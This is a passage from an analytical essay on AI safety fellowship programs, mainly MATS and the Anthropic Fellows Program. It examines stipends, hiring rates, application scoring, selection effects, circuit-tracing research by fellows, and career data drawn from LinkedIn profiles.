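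How much is lost when a new organization fails depends on what its founders would otherwise have done. Hobbhahn argued in 2023 that little would be lost even if more than half of new organizations failed, because many of the people involved could not have found other work in AI safety. He estimated from his experience of hiring that there were 2 to 20 times as many suitable people as places for them, depending on how much training they would need. A fellow with an offer from an interpretability team gives up much more, including a good job and an experienced manager. Fellows with such offers are also likely to be among those investors and grantmakers most want to support.

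New organizations also compete for grants. Ajeya Cotra, who was responsible for technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, told Hobbhahn that she was the only person there working mainly on them. She also had a higher bar for funding someone to start an organization than for funding their training or PhD, because new organizations with young founders often ran into complications. With so few people assessing proposals, time spent supporting one group of alumni was not available for another applicant, even when there was enough money for both.

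## The Anthropic Fellows Program and hiring by frontier labs

Fellows who join a frontier lab don't have to raise money, and one lab, Anthropic, now runs its own fellowship. It announced the Anthropic Fellows Program as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, starting in March 2025. Anthropic mainly wanted to help mid-career technical professionals move into AI safety research, though people at any career stage could apply. More than 200 people have now taken part, and Anthropic publishes the share it later hires.

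### How the program works

Anthropic planned for the pilot to last six months. Fellows now work full time for four months, with a possible extension. Anthropic's researchers pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and develop it with a mentor, aiming for a public result such as a paper.

Anthropic offered fellows $3,850 a week in its call for the May and July 2026 cohorts. That is about $16,700 a month, more than two and a half times MATS's current cash stipend, although MATS also covers housing. Anthropic also budgets about $15,000 a month for each fellow's computing. Over four months, the stipend and computing come to about $127,000 per fellow, excluding the mentor's time. This pay makes it easier for an engineer to leave a good job and try safety research, but it also attracts people who could have entered the field without help.

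### Circuit tracing and the two fellows who built the tool

Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, fellows in the first cohort, built a public version of the Anthropic interpretability team's method for tracing how a language model arrives at an answer. Their mentors, Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, had worked on the original method.

Circuit tracing uses transcoders, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda studied at MATS, to break the model's computation into "features", each of which ideally stands for one concept. It then measures how strongly each feature influences later ones. This is normally difficult because a language model is nonlinear, so one feature's influence depends on the others. Circuit tracing avoids this problem by freezing the nonlinear parts, such as the attention patterns that determine which earlier words the model draws on, at their values for a particular prompt. The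 input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from the prompt and earlier features, and the software can calculate each contribution exactly.

The result is a graph that runs from the words of the prompt, through the features, to the model's answer. Users remove the weak links and label the features that remain. They can then change a feature's value and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. Because the method freezes attention, the graph often doesn't show why the model attended to one word over another. Transcoder errors also sometimes account for much of what the graph shows.

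Anthropic released the circuit-tracing software on 29 May 2025, about ten weeks after the fellows were due to start (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Decode Research, which Bloom co-founded, added it to Neuronpedia, a website where people can trace circuits without writing code. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues reported in *circuit-tracer* (2025) that the software worked on models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open-source tools.

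No public version of the method existed when the fellows began, but by the time their paper came out, the nonprofit EleutherAI had also released one. So outside researchers would probably have had some version of the tool in 2025 without the fellowship. The program made it available sooner and perhaps easier to use.

Hanna was already an interpretability researcher before the fellowship, so it did not bring him into the field. According to his website, he had taken part in a Redwood Research program in January 2023, co-written a paper on how the language model GPT-2 compares numbers, and won a grant from OpenAI. After the fellowship he went back to his PhD at the University of Amsterdam. He has since written a paper with Ameisen that uses transcoder circuits to study how language models plan ahead, so the fellowship gave him a lasting collaborator and probably influenced his choice of methods.

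Piotrowski seems to have stayed at Anthropic. The November 2025 paper lists his affiliation as Anthropic and Hanna's as Amsterdam, although both did the work as fellows and Anthropic does not formally employ its fellows. If he did stay, a count of hires would include him but not Hanna, even though they had the same mentors and built the same tool. Hanna's unfinished PhD is a more likely explanation for their different outcomes than any difference in ability.

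Two other fellows, Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi, led an interpretability study of "persona vectors", which VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic* describes as directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to personality traits. In June 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team published a fellowship project on a new kind of sparse autoencoder. Anthropic does not report how many of its interpretability fellows it hired, so the rates below cover all research areas.

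### From 40% to "over 35%"

Anthropic has described its hiring of fellows in four ways within a year.

| When published | Rate | Fellows covered | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 40% | First cohort | Joined Anthropic full time |
| Call for May and July 2026 | over 40% | "Previous cohorts" | Received a full-time offer |
| May 2026 | 25-50% | "Previous cohorts" | Received a full-time offer |
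| Call for January 2027 | over 35% | "Past cohorts" | Joined Anthropic to work full time on AI safety |

Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Fellows Program* (2025) reported the first rate from Anthropic's Twitter announcement. The second rate probably covers nearly the same people, because applications for those cohorts closed on 12 January 2026, when fellows who had started in October would have had little time to finish and receive offers. If the first cohort had 10 to 15 people, as planned, 40% would be only four to six people. With a cohort of 12, the margin of error would be about 28 percentage points either way, so the lower rate published later is not evidence that the program got worse.

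Anthropic (2026) presumably gave a range in May because the offer rate varied between cohorts. Chance could explain all of this variation. If every fellow had a 37% chance of an offer, between 20% and 54% of a cohort of 32 would usually receive one.

The most recent rate, from Anthropic's call for the January 2027 cohort, is also the strictest. It excludes fellows who declined an offer and any who took a job at Anthropic outside safety. If it applied to all 200 fellows, it would mean at least 70 hires. But the July 2026 cohort was still in the program when applications for the January cohort closed. If only 120 fellows had finished, the rate would mean at least 42 hires.

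Anthropic knows whom it has hired, so these rates avoid the missing answers that weaken MATS's alumni surveys. However, they cover only one employer, so a fellow who went to Google DeepMind is counted the same as one who left the field. Anthropic says it has supported "many more" fellows into safety work elsewhere, but gives no number.

### A four-month job trial

The program also lets Anthropic try out potential employees. Anthropic looks for applicants who would be interested in working there full-time, and tells them that doing well in the program may show they are a good fit. It checks their references, then gives them technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion, much as it might for a job.

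The hiring rate depends on Anthropic's decisions as well as on what fellows learn. Suppose the program takes 100 people and Anthropic hires 35. Those 35 might have been good enough for a job on the first day, with nobody learning anything during the program. Or 10 might have been good enough at the start and 25 more become so. Or 60 might have been good enough, but Anthropic had only 35 posts.

As at MATS, a job trial can still change fellows' careers even if it teaches them nothing. Anthropic does not require fellows to have a PhD, published papers or experience in machine learning, so some must have CVs that would not have got them an interview for a research job.

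Fellows whom Anthropic would have hired anyway may lose time. In summer 2025, Anthropic advertised about 32 fellowship places alongside full-time jobs on a new "AI psychiatry" interpretability team, in posts reproduced by the cryptocurrency exchange OKX. A strong interpretability researcher could have applied for either. Someone who took the fellowship and then got the job started it four months later than necessary, though they did much the same work during the fellowship.

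Visa rules probably also raise the hiring rate. Anthropic sponsors visas for employees but not for fellows, so fellows must already have the right to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. This screens out people whose immigration status could have made them harder to hire.

Anthropic is unusually well placed to compare applicants who just missed a fellowship with fellows who barely got in, because it can check how many of each it hired within the next 18 months without surveying anyone. If it hired 10% of the near misses and 35% of these fellows, the program would have caused most of those fellows' jobs at Anthropic. The comparison would not show whether the field gained anyone, since some of the near misses might have found safety jobs elsewhere.

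### When a lab hires a fellow, who loses the job?

Suppose that a fellow's work at a lab is worth *v*, that the next-best candidate's would have been worth *w*, and that *d* is the chance that hiring the fellow keeps this candidate out. If both would otherwise have worked outside the field, the field gains on average

*v* − *d* × *w*

Suppose the fellow's work is worth 10 and the other candidate's is worth 9. If the lab has a fixed number of positions, *d* is 1 and the field gains only 1. If the lab hires everyone who is good enough, *d* is 0 and the field gains 10. The value of a fellowship could therefore differ tenfold depending on the lab's hiring policy.

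The program's growth is evidence that Anthropic does not have a small, fixed number of posts for fellows. It hired four to six people from the first cohort, assuming that cohort was as large as planned, and has now hired dozens of fellows in total. If the number of posts were fixed, the share of fellows it hired would have fallen sharply as the program expanded. But Anthropic may have moved posts from ordinary recruitment to the fellowship. To rule this out, we would need to know how many safety researchers it hired in total, and whether it left posts empty when it found no suitable candidates.

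People who know the labs disagree about how many more researchers the labs can absorb. In a 2025 discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, one commenter wrote that organizations like Anthropic and DeepMind "can consume tons of talent". In 2024, Kidd argued that MATS probably strengthens the applicant pool for lab safety teams and so leads to more hires overall, but in the same discussion he thought labs were unlikely to keep hiring because each additional researcher would add less. Anthropic's growth since then suggests that he was too pessimistic about demand, at least there.

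In 2024, a Microsoft employee described headcount there as very scarce, and Nanda believed that Redwood Research was not hiring. A candidate who lost a place at Anthropic to a fellow might therefore have had few other options that year. Most likely, a lab sets a rough budget for the year but stretches it for someone exceptional. In that case, *d* is low for the best fellows and close to 1 for those who only just get an offer.

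The formula also assumes that the fellow had nothing useful to do elsewhere. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, argues that many of the people Anthropic's safety teams and similar organizations are now hiring could achieve more by building programs that bring others into the field. If she is right about a particular fellow, the field could lose when a lab hires that fellow, even if the fellow displaced nobody.

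### Does a job at a frontier lab count as a success?

In the comments on the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Akash Wasil, who works in AI policy, questioned MATS fellows' enthusiasm for labs. He argued that labs need much less help finding people than governments do, because labs are so popular and can pay so well. This is close to saying that *d* is high for labs and low for government institutes. He also thought MATS was partly responsible for what fellows wanted, since it chose both the mentors and the fellows. ERA, another fellowship, had planned for two thirds of its fellows to work on AI governance.

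Kidd replied that MATS had approached 25 governance researchers about mentoring and that seven had expressed interest. He added that many of the fellows worked on interpretability and that some of the best teams in that area were at labs.

Nanda defended lab jobs, though he called himself "obviously pretty biased" because he worked at DeepMind. He argued that whoever builds AI as capable as people needs an excellent safety team, and that some research is possible only with direct access to the most advanced models. He also thought labs were better places for inexperienced researchers to learn engineering. He was defending only jobs on alignment and similar teams, and he agreed that it would be bad if fellows were joining capabilities teams.

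For interpretability fellows, his case was strong in 2024. Besides the three big labs, he could list only Apollo Research and some university groups as the main places to do mechanistic interpretability. Most of the alternatives Wasil suggested would have required fellows to change subject. Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute have since given them more choice.

The circuit-tracing project suggests that much interpretability research does not require a lab's own models. Anthropic's fellows mostly use open models and public services, and Hanna and Piotrowski demonstrated their tool on small models from Google and Meta. But they were reproducing a method that researchers inside Anthropic had invented. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, a newsletter about later circuit-tracing work by outside groups, credits Anthropic for releasing the tools with them. Interpretability research in universities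 may therefore depend on labs having strong teams that publish their methods.

#### Mentors' ratings of motivation

Wasil's objection was mainly about where fellows are most needed, while Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, worried more about what working at a lab does to people's judgement. Kidd had tried to reassure critics with ratings from winter 2023-24, in which mentors scored each fellow's commitment to reducing risks from AI. The median was 8 out of 10, and 85% of fellows scored at least 6. A score of 5 meant a fellow might switch focus entirely if safety work became too inconvenient.

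Habryka objected that many of the mentors worked at labs, so they had made the choice he was worried about. Kidd then split the ratings by the mentor's employer. Mentors at labs gave an average rating of 7.3, and other mentors gave 8.0. Of the fellows who scored 5 or lower, 63% had a mentor at a lab, compared with 27% of the rest. Kidd concluded that lab mentors either were stricter or had more fellows with weak motivation, and probably both. Habryka thought the second explanation much more likely.

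The ratings can't settle this, because lab mentors and other mentors scored different people. Having both kinds of mentor rate the same fellows would help. The low-scoring group was also small. Mentors evaluated 56 fellows, so 15% is about eight people, and 63% of those is about five. A fellow's motivation in a training program also may not last through several years of high pay and pressure to release products. Kidd shared some of this concern, and MATS was planning a workshop on safety culture at labs.

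#### Eight safety jobs for every capabilities job

Kidd gave the eight-to-one ratio in MATS's career data in 2026, in the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. It covers all research areas and employers. If 75% of alumni work in safety, the ratio implies that about 9% work on capabilities, or roughly 40 of the 446 fellows up to the end of 2025. Kidd had cited 3.7% from an alumni survey in 2024.

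He considers eight to one far better than necessary. He thinks a program would break even if it produced one typical safety researcher for every 100 capabilities researchers, though he also finds one for every 10 plausible. He reasons that few people work on safety, so each additional one matters more. Another commenter illustrated this with invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a program that adds 500 to each group improves the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1.

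With those numbers, a program that added 10 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher would leave the ratio unchanged, which matches Kidd's more cautious break-even point. A break-even point of 1 in 100 requires a further assumption, such as that an extra capabilities researcher makes little difference to a large lab. The argument also considers only the ratio. If capabilities researchers bring dangerous systems closer, the additional 500 do some harm even when the ratio improves.

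The boundary between safety and capabilities work is also unclear. One critic in the discussion argued that making current models behave reliably can speed up AI development without solving the harder problem of controlling much more capable systems. Conmy and Engels now work on post-training, which could reasonably count as either. But reclassifying some alumni would not change Kidd's conclusion. Even if seven of every eight safety alumni were really advancing capabilities, the ratio would be one to eight, still better than both of his break-even points, so anyone who rejects his conclusion must also reject those break-even points.

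The ratio doesn't address Habryka's objection, because he doubts the value of many of the safety jobs. In the same discussion, he distinguished programs that move people to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI from programs that help others understand what is happening. By that test, a fellow's job on a lab's safety team could count against the fellowship. To answer him, MATS and Anthropic would have to show what their alumni do inside the labs, such as whether they publish results that embarrass their employer or get a release delayed.

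## What MATS application records show about selection

MATS's May 2026 web report, which includes its 2025 alumni survey, is mainly about applications. It contains 31 short studies of the five cohorts from summer 2024 (6.0) to summer 2026 (10.0). According to MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, someone called Sanyu re-ran part of the scoring on older applications. This is presumably the program manager who, according to MATS's *Sanyu Rajakumar*, runs the application process, though the name doesn't establish who wrote the text.

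### The summer 2026 funnel

For summer 2026, MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time. A language model removed clearly unsuitable applicants and then graded the rest. On the empirical track, which was the largest, research skills made up half of the combined score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. About 600 people reached the mentors because of their scores, and MATS added others through different routes, such as a very high coding score. The full counts are in MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*.

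| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36% |
| Tested, interviewed or ranked by a stream | 519 | 24% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

Nearly two thirds of applicants were out of the process before any mentor considered them. "Ranked" means that at least one stream listed the person among those it wanted. The 63 people who were ranked but got no offer went on a waitlist.

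This process sorted applicants strongly. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* shows that mentors on the empirical track ranked 29% of applicants in the top fifth by combined score and under 1% of those in the bottom fifth. Much of that difference arose because few low scorers reached a mentor, but that is also a form of selection.

### What interpretability streams looked for

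Eight interpretability streams, not counting Nanda's, received applications from 604 people and ranked 41 of them. MATS estimated how much each of five scores mattered to those choices, with the other four held constant. Mathematics mattered most, and an applicant who scored one standard deviation higher in it had about 3.2 times the odds of being ranked. The multiple was about 2.2 for research skills and under 1.3 for each of machine learning engineering, software engineering and soft skills. Streams working on control and oversight gave most weight to software engineering and soft skills. The interpretability estimates use only the 325 applicants with complete scores, so the exact multiples are uncertain.

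Twelve weeks is too short to acquire a mathematician's training. In the research score, MATS counted experience closely related to the applicant's chosen streams in full and distant experience at 60%. Interpretability mentors were therefore choosing people who already had the ability, and often some of the experience, that an interpretability employer would want. This suggests a large selection effect.

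However, mathematics made up only 7% of the combined score that decided which applicants reached the mentors, so some whom interpretability mentors would have liked probably never got that far. They would be worth following up, because they resemble the fellows in the quality these streams valued most.

### Predicting admission and predicting performance

Until winter 2026, MATS gave applicants a standard coding test from the company CodeSignal. One measure of such a test is its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. The AUC is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one.

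Mentors later rated the fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and "mission alignment". A rank correlation measures how closely the fellows' order by test score matches their order by rating. It is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if they are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated.

MATS also used a formula to predict the ratings from several features of the application, including education and, in the later two cohorts, reviewers' scores. The share of variance explained is the percentage of the variation in ratings that the formula reproduces.

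| Cohort | Coding test and admission (AUC) | Coding test and ratings (correlation) | Variance in ratings explained by all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 8% |
| Summer 2025 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 34% |
| Winter 2026 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 26% |

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* is the source for the first two columns of results. Each correlation covers only 57 to 71 fellows. The three correlations pool to about −0.09, with a plausible range from −0.23 to +0.05, so a strong positive relationship among fellows is very unlikely. MATS calls this a paradox and recommended dropping the CodeSignal test or giving it less weight, but it still set a different coding test for autumn 2026.

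The results in the last column are weaker than they look, because MATS tested its formula on the same few fellows it used to fit it. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* gives samples of 57, 67 and 55 fellows, while *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* gives 37, 58 and 55 for the same results. The formula seems to have used five features in winter 2025 and nine in the later cohorts. With the larger samples, the same number of random features would explain about 9%, 14% and 17% of the variance. The usual correction for this reduces the results to roughly 0%, 24% and 12%.

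Human reviewers did somewhat better than the simplest automated method. Their four scores explained 16% of the variance in summer 2025 and 18% in winter 2026. A language model's counts of each applicant's skills, sorted by level of experience, explained 5% and 6%, about as much as random features would. MATS's full automated scoring for summer 2026 was more elaborate, but nobody has yet compared it with mentors' ratings.

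### Why weak prediction does not mean weak selection

The ratings cover only people whom MATS admitted. So even if applications barely predict how fellows perform, it doesn't follow that MATS might as well have picked them at random, or that the program caused their later success.

Suppose eight people apply to a program and we somehow know how good each one's research would be without it.

| Test score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
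|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research quality without the program | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 7 |

Across all eight applicants, the correlation between score and quality is 0.76, so the test predicts quality very well. The program admits the four with the highest scores. Among those four, the correlation is zero, and an analyst who saw only them would conclude that the test was worthless. Their average quality is 6.5, compared with 2.5 for the applicants who were rejected. Even if the program taught its fellows nothing, they would still outperform the rejected applicants by four points because of selection alone.

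Statisticians call this range restriction. A correlation depends on people differing from one another, and admission removes most of the differences. In predicting which empirical applicants mentors would rank, MATS's combined score had an AUC of 0.82 across the whole pool but only 0.68 among applicants who reached the mentors. The drop overstates the effect of range restriction, because applicants who never reached a mentor could not be ranked.

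Range restriction alone usually shrinks a correlation without removing it, so a correlation slightly below zero probably has a further cause. MATS selects on more than coding. Suppose it scores coding and research ability out of 10 each, admits anyone with a total of at least 14, and both matter equally to performance. A fellow with 9 for coding and 5 for research will do as well as one with 5 and 9. Among fellows close to the bar, better coders tend to be weaker researchers, and the two differences cancel out.

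One sign of this is that fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for mission alignment in all three cohorts, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. MATS dismisses the correlations with individual ratings as small and inconsistent, but these three average about −0.25 across nearly 200 fellows, which would rarely happen by chance. Perhaps MATS admitted some people mainly as engineers and others mainly for their commitment to safety. If so, the engineers may owe their entry into the field to the program more than the other fellows do.

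*My MATS 11.0 application experience*, by a fellow admitted for autumn 2026, describes one such trade-off. The fellow reports a coding score of 435 out of 600, apparently near the bottom of the range, and a CV with no machine learning experience. But they had written one paper on automated planning and two in mathematics, and they got into an OpenAI safety stream.

Other selective programs have found the same pattern. In *A Critical Disconnect*, Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues compared application data with the later performance of new doctors at five emergency medicine programs and found little correlation. All those doctors had already finished medical school, so the result doesn't justify hiring people without medical training. The organizers of a student fellowship at Yale reached a similar view of their interviews in *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*. They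 pointed out that applicants had already been filtered by having to fill in a form, do some reading and turn up, and that the interview scores added little to this filtering.

### What mentors' ratings measure

The ratings are also a limited measure of performance. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that a single combined score captured between 60% and 69% of the variation in the four ratings in the four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026. That figure would be about 25% if the ratings had nothing in common and 100% if they always agreed.

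MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor's general impression of a fellow colours every rating. Good researchers might also simply be good at several things. Sharma and Basnet (2026), in *Beyond Unidimensionality*, studied experts' ratings of 9,669 professional footballers on 28 attributes and found that one overall factor explained 40.6% of the variation. That looks much lower, but a single factor captures less when there are more ratings to cover. If every pair among *k* ratings has the same correlation *r*, the factor's share is

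(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

The footballers' 40.6% then implies a typical correlation of about 0.38 between attributes, compared with 0.47 to 0.59 for MATS fellows. The mentors' ratings correlate more strongly than the football ratings, but not vastly more, and the skills they rate may be more closely related.

Different mentors mostly rate different fellows, so some of the variation in ratings comes from how strict each mentor is. If strictness accounted for half the variation, even a perfect test of research ability could explain only the other half. Mentors may also adjust their standards to the fellows they have. MATS reports that the average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over the four cohorts, and infers that changing selection would not improve quality much. Stable averages would also result if mentors treated about 7 as normal for a fellow.

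High ratings from mentors don't necessarily lead to other kinds of success either. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that the correlation between mentors' ratings and the grades for fellows' research plans was 0.23 in winter 2025, 0.11 in summer 2025 and 0.06 in winter 2026. The grades were also almost unrelated to whether fellows later published. A test that fails to predict ratings might therefore still predict papers or jobs. The analysis did not check whether application features predicted jobs.

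### Publications before and after MATS

MATS used a tracker of alumni publications to test whether application features predicted which fellows would publish after the program. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 in four cohorts for all the features combined. In the two cohorts where reviewers had scored applicants' publication records, that score contributed more to the prediction than any other single feature.

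The AUCs are not strong evidence, because MATS again fitted and tested the formula on the same people, between 21 and 87 in each cohort. Of the 87 fellows in the winter 2026 cohort, only 13 had a paper in the tracker about six months later. Fitting seven to nine random features to such a group would give an AUC of roughly 0.70 to 0.75, and MATS reports 0.75. Overfitting could also produce AUCs as high as those reported for the smaller cohorts.

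Still, it is very plausible that people who have published before will publish again, and this favours a selection account. Many of the fellows who wrote papers after MATS would then have been able to write them already, and some may even have had a paper under way when they arrived. But a comparison among fellows doesn't show how far ahead of the rejected applicants they would have been without MATS. For earlier publications to explain such a lead, they would have to both raise the chance of admission and predict what applicants do without the program. The weight that interpretability mentors gave to research skills supports the first condition, but nobody has tested the second at MATS.

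In the tracker, fellows who went on to an extension published more often than those who stopped after the main program, a result that is harder to attribute to selection alone. From winter 2023-24 to summer 2025, 134 of the 179 fellows whose latest stage was an extension (75%) had published something, compared with 69 of the 116 who stopped after the main program (59%). Unlike the alumni survey, this comparison doesn't depend on who chose to reply. Research-plan grades can't explain much of the gap, because they hardly predicted publication. Mentors' endorsements and fellows' own plans might, since someone who leaves for an engineering job has less reason to publish. But six or more extra months of funded research is also an obvious cause.

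### Applicants who try again

MATS has published little about rejected applicants other than those who applied again, and its data on returning applicants may include some former fellows. Of the summer 2026 applicants, 567 had applied before and 1,633 had not. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 15.2% of the returning applicants and 6.2% of the first-timers. Returning applicants therefore made up nearly half of everyone ranked.

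MATS attributes most of returning applicants' advantage to the early stages and writes that it narrows substantially once people reach the mentors. But on the empirical track, mentors still ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of newcomers, a larger gap in percentage points than in the full pool. The two groups had almost the same average combined score by then, so mentors must have seen something in returning applicants that the score didn't reflect.

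Rejected applicants may improve without MATS by gaining experience, publishing or joining another program. If so, fellows would also have made some progress without the fellowship. It is equally possible that mostly the strong applicants try again. MATS didn't record when these people had applied before or how close they had come to being accepted, so its data can't separate the two explanations.

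When a study uses rejected applicants as its comparison group, some of them will become fellows a year later. Dropping them would make the program look more effective than it is, as it would with the people Nanda turned away. It is safer to keep everyone in the group set by the original decision and accept that the gap between the groups will understate the program's effect.

### Choices near the cutoff

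The noise in selection is useful for a near-miss comparison. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* divides 575 applicants who reached the mentors into ten groups by combined score. From the lowest-scoring group to the highest, the share that mentors ranked was 19%, 7%, 30%, 2%, 28%, 16%, 26%, 28%, 35% and 38%.

Among people who reached the mentors, a high score helped but was far from decisive. In MATS's own table, mentors ranked 32 of the 173 people in the bottom three groups. Those 32 were about a quarter of everyone ranked, though some were probably trainees from Nanda's separate admissions. Despite these figures, MATS concludes that people in the bottom groups "essentially never get ranked" and suggests a minimum score at the 30th to 40th percentile.

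Applicants who advanced by other routes also suggest that MATS's score cutoff was noisy. Fourteen applicants missed the cutoff but reached the mentors because they were in the top 10% on the coding test. Mentors ranked five of them (36%), compared with 19% of all empirical applicants at the mentor stage. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* instead compares them with the 14 lowest-scoring people who advanced normally, none of whom mentors ranked. That comparison is uninformative because those 14 averaged 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 4, far below even the applicants whom MATS rejected at that stage, so they can't have advanced on their scores.

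Mentors also disagree with one another. The large joint stream with Anthropic and OpenAI set a five-hour test and rejected 80 of the people who took it. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that 29% of those 80 were still ranked, which must have been by other streams. The autumn 2026 fellow with the weak coding score applied to nine streams, and eight rejected the application. Some of this disagreement is reasonable because streams need different skills, but it means a place can depend on which mentors an applicant happens to choose.

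Selection may be less noisy in interpretability than in other areas. The five scores that MATS used to study mentors' choices distinguished ranked from unranked applicants with an AUC of 0.84 for interpretability streams, compared with 0.67 for streams that test models for dangerous capabilities. A comparison of interpretability fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection would therefore have to stay closer to the cutoff than in other areas.

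#### Which line to use

Comparing applicants just above and just below the combined-score cutoff is a poor way to measure the fellowship's effect, even though MATS already has that score for everyone. Passing the cutoff gives an applicant only a chance to be considered. If passing raised a borderline applicant's chance of becoming a fellow by 15 percentage points, and the fellowship raised a fellow's chance of a safety career by 20 points, the two groups would differ by only 0.15 × 20 = 3 points, which is too small to detect in any single cohort.

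The line between an offer and the waitlist is a much better place to compare applicants. Mentors wanted the people on both sides, and nearly everyone with an offer presumably becomes a fellow. Comparing the 63 waitlisted people with the 63 lowest-ranked people who got offers would have a margin of error of about 16 points, using the same invented success rates as before (80% and 60%). For interpretability alone, the 41 ranked people in one cohort are too few. If a third of them were waitlisted, the margin would be about 30 points, and reducing it to 13 would take around five such cohorts.

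There seems to be no published follow-up of rejected MATS applicants, waitlisted or not. Thomas-Walters found none in her audit, and the outcome data in MATS's own analysis cover only fellows. The publication tracker already has 584 entries, so looking up another 63 people would add little work. Winter 2026 is the first cohort for which the analysis had exact records of offers. Its applicants will reach the 18-month mark that Thomas-Walters proposes around mid-2027.

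## Career counts and influence surveys from outside MATS

Fellows often list both their fellowship and their current job on LinkedIn, so anyone can find out where many of them went without a program's records. Together, a count based on LinkedIn profiles, a review of a 2022 introductory course, and a funder's survey of people in the field cover far more people than MATS's own surveys. All three include every kind of AI safety work, and none has separate results for interpretability.

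### Counting careers from LinkedIn

For *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 profiles of current and former fellows from nine programs. MATS fellows were the largest group, at 218. The others include fellows from governance programs such as GovAI and from Tarbell, a fellowship for journalists, so many of the 647 were unlikely to do technical research.

Public profiles avoid the main weakness of alumni surveys, nonresponse, because someone who ignores a MATS questionnaire may still update their LinkedIn page. But Clay could find only people who mention their fellowship, and he estimates that these are a third to a half of all alumni. His 218 MATS profiles are 49% of the 446 fellows MATS had reported. One commenter suggested that people who leave the field may drop MATS from their profile because their new employers wouldn't recognize it, while some senior researchers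 may remove it to avoid unsolicited messages. The commenter thought people leaving the field were the more likely case, which would make the sample look more successful than alumni as a whole. Searching for each name on a program's own list of alumni would reduce this bias.

The result also depends on which jobs count as AI safety. Clay extracted the jobs partly with AI tools and judged them by eye, without a formal definition, and concluded that about 80% of the alumni in his sample were still working in AI safety. When readers were surprised by the high share, he pointed out that MATS had found a similar one. That is weak support, because MATS's rate in 2024 depended heavily on whether independent researchers counted. If Clay's sample covers half of all alumni, the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, even if he classified every profile correctly.

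When a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how many fellows now worked for frontier labs, and in which roles, Clay roughly estimated that 4.5%, or about 30 people, worked at these labs outside the safety teams. Some of them may not be making AI more powerful, since labs also employ lawyers, recruiters and policy staff. His two estimates imply about 18 people in safety for each person in a lab job outside it, compared with MATS's ratio of eight safety jobs to one capabilities job. The two ratios are compatible, because journalists and governance researchers rarely become engineers at a lab. If all 30 people had come from MATS, they would make up about 14% of its profiles, more than the roughly 9% that MATS's ratio implies.

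### When several programs claim the same career

Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Clay also recorded whether it came before or after the one he was counting.

| Program | Profiles | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after | Either or both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 647 | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) | 139 (21.5%) |
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) | 45 (20.6%) |
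| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) | 24 (20.3%) |
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) | 25 (29.8%) |

If every program counted all its own alumni, these 647 people would be counted at least 786 times. A funder who added up the programs' placements would overstate the number of people in the field by about a fifth, assuming that people with two fellowships were as likely as others to be working in it.

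The problem is smaller for a single program. Halving MATS's credit for each of the 45 people who had also been elsewhere would lower its total by about 10%. Subtracting the fellows who would have entered the field anyway might lower it much more, but we don't know how many there are.

The real overlap is probably larger than 21.5%. Clay warns that people often leave less competitive programs off their profiles, and current fellows have not yet had time to join another. His figures are also slightly inconsistent, since he found nine links between GovAI and IAPS, a policy fellowship, but records only four of the 12 IAPS fellows as having done another program. A commenter reported that, on average, about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before.

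More people went from another fellowship to MATS than from MATS to another fellowship. Its strongest links were with SPAR, a part-time remote mentoring program (13 people), AI Safety Camp (nine) and ARENA (seven). If SPAR raised someone's chance of getting into MATS by 20 percentage points, and MATS raised their chance of a research career by 20 points, then SPAR would raise their chance of a research career by 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 points by helping them get into MATS. Yet if the person succeeded, both programs could list them as a full success.

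Clay thought it inefficient that over 10% of fellows went on to another fellowship. A commenter disagreed, arguing that a fellowship combines mentoring with money for changing careers, and that some people need six months of support instead of three. On that view, the first program might deserve credit for a career that only becomes visible after the second.

### A course that recorded where people started

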